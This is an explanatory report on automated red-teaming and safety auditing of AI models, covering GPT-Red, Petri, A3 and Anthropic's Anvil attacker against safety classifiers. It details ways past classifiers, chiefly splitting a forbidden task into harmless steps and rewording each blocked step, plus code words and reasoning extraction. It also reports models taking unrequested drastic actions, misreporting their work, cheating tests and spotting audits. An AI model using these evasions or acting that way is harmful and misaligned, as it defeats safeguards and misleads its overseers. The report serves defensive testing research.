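GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks of the content policy, so its results are most informative about single text injections. A model that resists those injections may still be vulnerable to the gradual escalation used in Crescendo. The defender models trained by Liu and colleagues improved least against an attacker of that kind.

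OpenAI also built the attacker, the target and most of the tests. The human attacks are an exception, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed. Replaying them is therefore a static test, and static tests have made many weak defences look strong. GPT-Red's fresh attacks are adaptive, since it revises each one after seeing the target's response, but its training had included no model newer than GPT-5.5. The obvious next test is to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and measure its success rate again. When Hu and colleagues retrained their attacker after each repair to the target, it kept most of its success, though their target was much smaller and their repairs much simpler. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models.

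Outsiders can't run that test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. It has good reason to, since criminals could use the model to attack any company's agents. But this also means nobody else can check the published success rates or use GPT-Red to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. The code from Meta and from the single-model experiment is public, so other researchers can repeat that work, but on far weaker models.

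A more basic objection is that training can only make a successful injection less likely. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, made this point to Fortune (2025) about OpenAI's earlier automated attacks on its Atlas browser. He said red-teaming can catch obvious failures, but the underlying problem will remain until there are clearer limits on what such agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. The vending machine case supports his point, because checking the sender's account would have made the forged details irrelevant, whereas better training might only have made Vendy doubt them.

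### Newer models

OpenAI has continued to use automated attackers on other parts of its defences. For GPT-5.6, it used them to find universal jailbreaks (single templates that work on many forbidden requests), then improved the system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. For that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into making the model itself resist such requests.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, and refuses fewer harmless requests. It is also safer when a user asks it to act as an agent in committing fraud or planning violence. In all of these tests the user has the bad intentions, so they don't measure whether GPT-6 Astra is harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to hijack through a stranger's email.

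## Breaches of a model's written character, found and repaired automatically

GPT-Red's targets misbehave because an opponent deceives them, but models also break their rules when nobody is attacking them. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which Google's chatbot abruptly told a user to die during an academic conversation about elder care.

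Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, covers character as well as dangerous subjects. For example, the models should not be sexist or imply that they had a childhood. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have built three tools to find or fix breaches of these rules. Petri searches for breaches in long simulated conversations, abstractive red-teaming searches for ordinary questions that cause them, and A3 retrains a model to remove them.

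### Petri plays the user and the world around the target

Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of a situation to set up. An auditor model then makes a plan, writes the target model's system prompt and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, such as a mailbox search, the auditor invents the result. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

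Whereas PAIR and GOAT each try to get one forbidden answer, a Petri auditor might only give the target model an opportunity to misbehave. A judge model then reads the transcript for any misbehavior. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 scales, including one for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). For each scale, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that justify it, so researchers can go straight to the worst transcripts.

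For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and scored overall misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best with about 0.15, just ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o all scored above 0.4. Anthropic called the comparison "very provisional".

The individual transcripts were more informative. Some targets, working as agents in fictional companies, found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave the agent and whether the company's leaders were involved. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for this behaviour and GPT-5 scored about 0.25, which fell to under 0.05 without the freedom to act. Some models tried to report companies for putting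 sugar in candy, which suggests they were following the plot of a whistleblower story more than weighing the harm.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies scored the transcripts, to reduce the risk that a Claude judge favours Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misreporting them.

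These scores are useful for comparing models, but they depend on which seeds the researchers wrote, so they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Coverage is also limited. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's document into 205 separately testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will see the results as neutral.

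### When the target suspects a test

Sonnet 4.5's good score is also less reliable because the model often speculated that it was in a test. A target that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, in which case the audit underestimates the risk.

Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks implausible. The researchers also rewrote the older seeds with more concrete detail. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%, but models can be suspicious without mentioning it. The changes also made the temptations less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a lower score for misbehaviour could mean only that the target didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

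Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure realism without relying on the target's own statements. They show a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. They preferred this to asking whether a single transcript was a test, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests.

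The researchers tried it on five scenarios about cheating. In each, a user asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes a test, and forbids the agent to edit the test. The test contains a condition that no correct program can meet, so the agent has to admit failure or cheat. With ordinary Petri, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. The judge had often cited "too clean" code as its reason for recognising an audit, and did so much less often after the change.

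The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Perhaps suspicion of being tested had not been affecting its behaviour on these tasks. But the judge still identified the audit about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

Adding real materials also has limits. In another scenario, the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has the means to block the shutdown. The real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, because the situation itself is recognizable as a test. The judge was also more suspicious of real conversations when they involved harmful requests. A model with the same tendency might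 be suspicious in real cases of misuse too, in which case the audit would be less misleading than its win rate suggests.

Newer models are harder to fool into treating a test as real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) have the auditor draft four versions of each move. A copy of the target criticises each draft, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

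| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, revised moves | Worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The last column shows that an unrealistic audit can overstate or understate a model's bad behaviour. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. Those conditions never occurred together in realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the ordinary audits made openly, but went along with them when they were part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

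The requests had become subtler and more gradual, so reduced suspicion does not explain all of this. The audits also drifted from their seeds, especially with GPT-5.5, although its score fell even in audits that stayed on their subject.

The extra realism is expensive. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about the same amount on longer audits with more attempts, they found more worrying behaviour than the revised moves did, but in less realistic conversations. They also tried an add-on called DISH, which runs the target inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code. On coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the rate stayed at or below 3% for the four other models.

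### Searching for kinds of question

Abstractive red-teaming partly avoids this problem because it uses the kind of questions real users ask. Rahn and colleagues wanted to find failures that are too rare for a fixed list of test questions to catch but will still occur among millions of users. Perfecting a single prompt doesn't help much, since no real user is likely to type it. Their method therefore searches for categories, which are descriptions that fit many questions, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

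The researchers collected 1.4 million real questions and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten features of each. From these they trained one small model to write plausible categories and another to write questions that fit a given category. For each of 12 principles drawn from Claude's constitution, they also trained a reward model that scores how badly an answer breaks the principle. A category's score is the average over 16 new questions:

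R(c) = (1/16) · Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a question from category c, yᵢ is the target's answer and r is the reward model's score.

They tried two ways of searching for high-scoring categories. Category-Level RL trains the category writer with reinforcement learning and leaves the question writer alone, which keeps the questions natural. Query-Category Iteration trains nothing:

```
pool = the 5 worst answers to questions from 240 random categories
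repeat:
    features = 5 features that the pool's questions share,
               as listed by a language model
    for size = 0 to 5:
        40 times:
            category = that many of the features, picked at random
                       (for size 0, a random new category)
            question = question_writer(category)
            answer   = target(question)
            score    = reward_model(question, answer)
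    pool = the 5 highest-scoring pairs, old and new
```

Trying subsets of the features shows which ones matter. If questions about Paris score highly whatever their format, the next description will tend to omit the format. Each search soon settles on the kind of question it started near, so the researchers ran 15 searches at once.

The baseline was to draw categories at random, which is roughly what waiting for real users to find the failures would amount to. Each method could put 102,400 questions to the target. These are the average scores of the best categories found for GPT-4.1 Mini:

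| Principle | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support for AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within a row. The reward model learned from pairs of answers. If two scores differ by d, the model's estimated probability that the higher-scoring answer is the worse breach is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The difference of 4 in the row on illegal activity corresponds to a probability of 98%. Both methods beat random sampling in every comparison. The iterative search needed fewer questions to do so, while reinforcement learning usually reached slightly higher final scores.

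This comparison is weaker evidence about innocent questions than it seems, because the researchers switched off a filter that rejects questions openly asking for bad behaviour. One of the best categories for GPT-4.1 Mini consisted of orders to insult the user in Spanish. OpenAI's rules allow this, so the model broke a principle from Claude's constitution but not necessarily its own developer's policy. As in Meta's MART, the same reward model guided the search and graded the result, which may inflate the gain.

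With the filter on, the searches found failures that are harder to excuse. When users asked Claude Opus 4.1 for ten business ideas in the unofficial but legal grey market for cars, it often suggested felonies such as staging accidents for the insurance money. Other findings are more debatable. When asked in Chinese for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described fond childhood memories as its own. The researchers counted this as a false claim to a life history, but a user might well have wanted a first-person essay.

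### How often a category fails

For a few categories, Rahn and colleagues measured how often one bad behaviour occurred. They wrote a yes-or-no test for the behaviour, drew a new question from the category for each trial, and had GPT-4.1 Mini judge the answer. The category success rate is the share of trials in which the behaviour occurred.

One category for Claude 3.5 Haiku is questions in Russian that request a certain number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. In 29.2% of trials, the answer presented migrants as a problem, often with the phrase "aggressive migrants". The researchers then changed one feature at a time, for example replacing Paris with Rome, or Russian with Ukrainian. Every change they tried lowered the rate. A tester who had asked only in English, or only about London, could easily have missed the problem.

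To estimate the harm, a developer also needs to know how often users ask such questions. If a service receives N questions, a share s of them fall into the category and a fraction f of the answers are bad, the expected number of bad answers is

N · s · f.

Suppose a service gets 100 million questions a day and one in a million is of this kind. If the model fails on 29% of them, users would receive about 29 such answers a day. The researchers measured the failure rate but not how often users ask such questions. Adding a feature to a category can raise its failure rate while reducing the number of real questions that fit it. Reinforcement learning in particular tended to add many features, sometimes ten or more, so its top categories may matter less in practice than broader ones with lower failure rates.

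A plain-language description is easier to act on than a single bad prompt. Rahn and colleagues suggest three uses for the categories, none of which they tested. Developers could amend the written rules, generate training examples, or build classifiers that flag risky conversations, the kind of repair Anthropic makes with Anvil.

### A3 turns one bad answer into a repair

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates the training repair. Its agent starts from one example of bad behaviour, such as one from a Petri audit, and works out how far the problem extends. It guesses what made the target fail, then generates 20 harmful questions to test the guess and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. The agent can see how often the target failed on all the previous questions, and it forms each new guess by changing at most two things about an earlier one. Ten rounds produce about 55 guesses, or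 roughly 1,100 questions of each type.

The agent keeps some of the most unusual guesses out of training, to check later whether the repair extends to new kinds of questions. It then fine-tunes the target on the rest, training only a small set of added weights. The agent mixes in the harmless questions to limit overrefusal, and ordinary training data to help the model keep its other skills. It trains up to 30 versions, adjusting the mixture and the training settings after each. It aims for a failure rate under 5%, a loss of at most one point on tests of general ability, and as few false alarms on harmless questions as possible.

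Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and three faults: giving in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer, taking sides in politics, and yielding to jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks. The agent reduced all three. For the first fault, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time on held-out kinds of question, slightly over the target, and was wrongly stubborn on 1.1% of the harmless ones. Putting 20 examples in the prompt instead of retraining left the failure rate at 35%.

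The improvements were smaller on other researchers' tests. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate fell from 68% but was still 42%, and on a test of political neutrality, the score rose from 46% to 70%. The gap between 5% on the agent's held-out questions and 42% on the sycophancy benchmark suggests that the held-out questions, though unusual, resembled the agent's training questions more than other people's do. General ability hardly changed on the two tests the researchers used.

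A3 did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, which easily lost existing knowledge during training. With the manually chosen settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by making ordinary data 85% of the training mixture, but the remaining 15% reduced sycophantic failures by only about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to include the safety examples in a model's general training instead of adding them afterwards. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-Red's attacks, on a much larger scale.

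A3 chooses the data and settings for a fixed training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent the method as well. For each of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, five agents proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour per attempt and compared scores. A monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. Attempts that clearly damaged the model's general ability didn't count.

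For all ten faults, the winning methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the repaired models did better in Petri audits on almost all of the faults. Improving a single benchmark was not enough for a repair to generalise. The agents' best methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers, but this comparison is unfair to the researchers. They could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

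In those experiments, Petri was an independent check because the agents never optimised for it. In a further run on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents did optimise for Petri's scores, and all ten faults became less common. Those gains are less convincing, since a method can also raise the score by suiting Petri's judge or by teaching the target to recognise an audit.

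## Anthropic's Anvil and the classifiers it attacks

A3 removes a fault by retraining the model itself. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic also protects its models with external safety classifiers. In November 2026 the company announced Anvil, an attacker built from its own Claude models that searches for ways past those classifiers. Anvil did better than people in nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons, often taking hours or days where people had taken weeks.

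### How written rules become a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the defence, which starts from a "constitution". Here the word means a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block, not the document on Claude's character. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. The permitted cases matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones might learn to block every mention of the subject.

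Anthropic turns the list into a filter in four steps:

1. Researchers write down the permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
2. Claude writes a large number of prompts and replies of each kind.
3. The researchers vary these examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train two classifiers on the results, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the model's reply. They add a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to limit overrefusal.

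Anthropic generates the training data from the rules, so it doesn't have to wait for real attacks to provide examples. When someone finds a new kind of jailbreak, the company can revise the rules, generate more examples and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users by 0.38 percentage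 points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The 4.4% comes from a static attack set. In a public contest in February 2025, people could adapt their attacks as they tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week, four of the 339 participants had, and one of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

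The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness.

### The 2026 classifiers read both sides of a conversation

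In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the first design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text and has the model reassemble them, so the prompt classifier never receives the request in one piece. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words, which the reply classifier can't decode because it doesn't receive the prompt.

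Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions on a difficult science exam correctly, but only 49% under one attack of this kind and 32% under another. A criminal would therefore get worse advice, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's accuracy only slightly.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a reply about food flavourings, which looks harmless unless it is read with the message that made "food flavourings" a code for chemicals.

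The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two older classifiers together, so the researchers looked for savings. They first put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, and because it never refuses anything itself, its false alarms do little harm. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs about a third, and about 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The average cost is then

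1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The second saving was to replace the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As the guarded model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the result:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b,

where hₜ stands for the activations at token t, and a higher zₜ means that the text is more likely to be harmful. The model has to compute hₜ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passed 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, for an average cost of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

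The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify an exchange while the reply is still being written. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error by e^zₜ, which concentrates training on the passages the probe scores as most suspicious. They also averaged z over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

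The researchers paid testers to attack each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
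|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is beyond doubt, but the final gain in robustness could be due to chance. If the final design were as weak as the two-stage version, the expected number of serious breaks in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time.

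In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final design, no paid tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. The two-stage version had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has also built an automated attack that gets past Anthropic's classifiers.

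The final design refuses one request in 2,000 (0.05%), counting justified refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is modest. An average over all users also obscures the effect on biologists and chemists. When the researchers tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless work.

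### How Anvil searches for a way through

People outside a company can attack a released model for weeks or months, but its developer may have only hours or days to test it before release. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to have an internal method by January 2027 that was at least as good at finding chemical and biological jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. It declared the goal met on 6 October.

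智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement, describes Anvil as an extension of an earlier Anthropic tool called Investigator Agent. Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions in parallel, and each attacks the target model together with its classifiers. Researchers can supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or making it in a foreign language. After each reply, the session adjusts its attack and tries again.

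Anvil also has tools for probing the classifier's score, an advantage over ordinary customers much like the probabilities that Google gave its attackers.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, whereas Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general ability to reason and act as an agent. Anthropic found that Anvil usually succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, which fits the scaling trend that Panfilov and colleagues measured. Each new Claude model should therefore make Anvil a better attacker without further research, but the model may also be a more capable target and more useful to criminals.

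### Why splitting a task works so well with rephrasing

In the cyber tests, Anvil mostly split a forbidden task into steps that looked harmless individually, and reworded or translated each blocked step until a version got past the classifier. More than 84% of its sessions contained at least five of these rewording attempts in a row.

Splitting exploits the fact that harmless parts can combine into something harmful. For example, a school's tutoring assistant might be forbidden to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks it for an outline, then for an example of a good opening, then for help with a paragraph on each point. An honest pupil might make any of these requests, but by the end the assistant has written the essay. Crescendo also spreads a request over many messages, but it gradually moves the conversation towards something forbidden, whereas the last step in splitting can be as innocent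 as the first.

The two methods are much stronger together, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a task has k steps and each message has a probability p of getting past the classifier. An attacker who has to restart the whole task after every block needs about 1/p^k runs. One who can retry the blocked step needs about k/p messages. If the task has 10 steps and the classifier blocks 90% of messages (p = 0.1), the first attacker needs about 10 billion runs and the second about 100 messages.

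A developer can make retrying harder by ending the conversation or suspending the account after several blocks, though this also penalizes honest users who set off false alarms. A classifier can evaluate the whole conversation, but it will still miss steps that the attacker spreads over several conversations or accounts. Anthropic therefore combines its classifiers with offline monitoring, limits on access and a quick response to new jailbreaks.

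### Anvil and the bounty hunters in biology

In one bounty on a biology classifier, people spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks looking for jailbreaks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then ran Anvil on the same eight questions against three generations of the classifier, for 24 pairings. Anvil's jailbreak was more severe than the best human one in 23 pairings and equally severe in the other.

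Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significantly harmful information. Comparing hours overstates its advantage over people, because it runs many sessions at once. Comparing by number of requests is fairer, and Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average for the same number sent. The human effort was also rather small, since the 430 hours are about a seventh of what people spent on the 2025 prototype and a quarter of what they spent on the probe-and-classifier design.

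Anvil also did better on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the two best templates from its latest bounty with three of Anvil's, and Anvil's were worse for the defender both on average and in the worst case. Universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because an attacker can find one once and then use it on many questions or sell it.

People still had more varied ideas. Anthropic sampled both sides' attacks, had Claude describe the strategy behind each, and grouped the descriptions into 54 kinds.

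| Who used the strategy | Kinds | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| People and Anvil | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People therefore used 48 of the 54 kinds of strategy, and Anvil used 36. A company that replaced its bounty programme with Anvil would have missed a third of the kinds in these samples. The strategies that only people used scored lower, but that may be partly because people carried them out less well, since Anvil usually scored higher when both used the same strategy. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil the 18 kinds it missed as starting strategies.

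Researchers may have supplied some of the 30 shared strategies, so Anvil may not have discovered all of them itself. A strategy missing from a sample may also have appeared elsewhere in the records. Severity is hard to score consistently too, which is why Anthropic has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks.

### Anvil and the experts in cybersecurity

A biology jailbreak succeeds once a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but in the cyber tests the target had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated system without setting off the classifiers. Anthropic used four sets of tasks, two of them its own. Of the other two, ExploitBench V8 has 41 tasks, each built on an old flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and ExploitGym uses old flaws in open-source software.

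Anvil got a guarded Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, it needed about 2,800 messages per task on average.

A direct comparison tested Anvil and outside experts on six tasks and four versions of the service, again 24 pairings. The experts tried 22 pairings and reported breaking 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic counts a break only if the guarded model does every step itself, so only two of the experts' breaks count. Under the same rule, Anvil broke all 24 pairings, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

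The strict rule makes sense for testing the classifiers, because an unguarded helper model may have done exactly the part the classifiers would have blocked. It is less suitable for estimating the danger, since a criminal can use two models as easily as the experts did. By the looser standard, the experts broke half of the pairings they tried, still well below Anvil's success rate.

In another cyber test, two expert teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.

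Anthropic also compared Anvil with its best earlier attacker on 124 tasks, giving both a similar budget. The older system could rewind a conversation after a block but had no tools for probing the classifier's score or exploring complicated strategies. It completed 75 tasks, and Anvil completed 118. With only the older system, Anthropic would have wrongly recorded at least 43 tasks as safely blocked.

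That result is a reason for caution about earlier figures. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that an internal attacker with 400 turns and the ability to rewind succeeded on 5.4% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may well be more resistant than Opus 4.8, but a better attacker could raise both rates.

### Counting the requests it takes to break a safeguard

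If Anvil gets through nearly every time, its attack success rate is close to 100% against both a poor classifier and a much better one, so the developer can't use that rate to choose between them. Anthropic therefore also measures how many requests Anvil has to send before it succeeds.

On the cyber tasks, most attacks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards made an attack up to 28 times as expensive. Anvil still got through, but a classifier that adds this much work has some value, particularly if each blocked message may draw attention to the account.

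Anthropic used the measure in most detail on a different problem, the leaking of hidden reasoning. Claude models reason privately before they answer, and classifiers are meant to stop users from extracting that reasoning. A likely motive is to prevent distillation, in which another company trains a model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts.

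The researchers gave Anvil tasks in mathematics, science and programming and graded how completely the target revealed its reasoning, counting a leak above a set level as substantial. The "cost to break" is the number of requests Anvil has to send before half of its sessions produce a substantial leak.

Suppose that, in five sessions each, an attacker breaks an old classifier after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 300 requests, and a new one after 30, 60, 120, 240 and 900. With a limit of 1,000 requests per session, the attack success rate is 100% for both, but the median rises from 40 requests to 120, so a typical break takes three times as many. Unlike an average over successes, the median also accounts for sessions that never succeed. If the hardest session never broke the new classifier, the median would still be 120, but the average over the other four would fall and make the classifier look weaker.

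The real figures showed a similar improvement:

| Model | Requests with an early classifier | Requests with the current classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times |

Fable 5.1 is still the easier target, since with the current classifiers it takes Anvil less than half as many requests as Opus 5.5.

A program can send 9,000 requests in a short time, so the increase alone would not stop a determined attacker, but it is more useful when combined with account checks. Suppose nearly all of an attacker's requests are blocked and Anthropic closes an account after 50 blocks. The attacker would now use up about 180 accounts to reach the halfway point on Opus 5.5, compared with about 53 with the early classifier. Buying or faking an account costs much more than sending another message, and it leaves traces.

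The numbers also depend on the attacker, since a better version of Anvil would need fewer requests. Anthropic can therefore compare classifiers only if it uses the same attacker on the same tasks. The halfway point describes a typical task. This is the right measure of the risk that someone will copy a model's abilities, because copying takes a great many leaks, but for a biological weapon the easiest successful attack matters more.

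In a separate test, human experts and Anvil both tried to extract hidden reasoning. The people sent about 2.04 million requests and found their first substantial leak after about 102,200, which took them more than 27 hours. Anvil sent about 132,000 requests in 649 sessions and found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, about 1/235 as many. A first success can owe a lot to luck, so better evidence is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent 102,200 requests. Anvil was faster and covered more tasks in this test, but it did not find anything more serious, since the worst leaks on each side were about equally complete.

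### The test library and real traffic

A full Anvil run takes about a day, which is slow for comparing several versions of a classifier. Anthropic therefore built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Running the library takes about three hours and ranks the versions by strength in the same order as the full run.

The library works as a regression test. It is harder to pass than a list of old prompts because Anvil can revise its attack when the classifier blocks it. But the library contains only strategies that have worked before, so Anthropic still needs full runs to find new ones.

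Anthropic checked the leak classifiers in two further ways. When it replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly eightyfold improvement. But the cost to break the classifier rose only about threefold for an attacker that adapts. The tests of Gemini's defences had shown the same gap between replayed and adaptive attacks.

It also measured how often real users' attempts to extract reasoning succeeded. The rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1. These results suggest that when a classifier becomes harder for Anvil to break, it also becomes harder for real attackers to break. Few of the methods covered so far have evidence from real users, since most attackers and defenders have been tested against each other only in laboratories.

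Anthropic cautions that it made several other improvements in the same period, so the fall can't be credited to Anvil alone. The October report on distillation describes new defences that, on early evidence, had reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The success rate in real traffic would also have fallen, even with the same classifier, if the most skilled attackers had given up or moved to another company's model. The count may also be missing attempts that Anthropic failed to recognise.

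### Who else can run such an attacker

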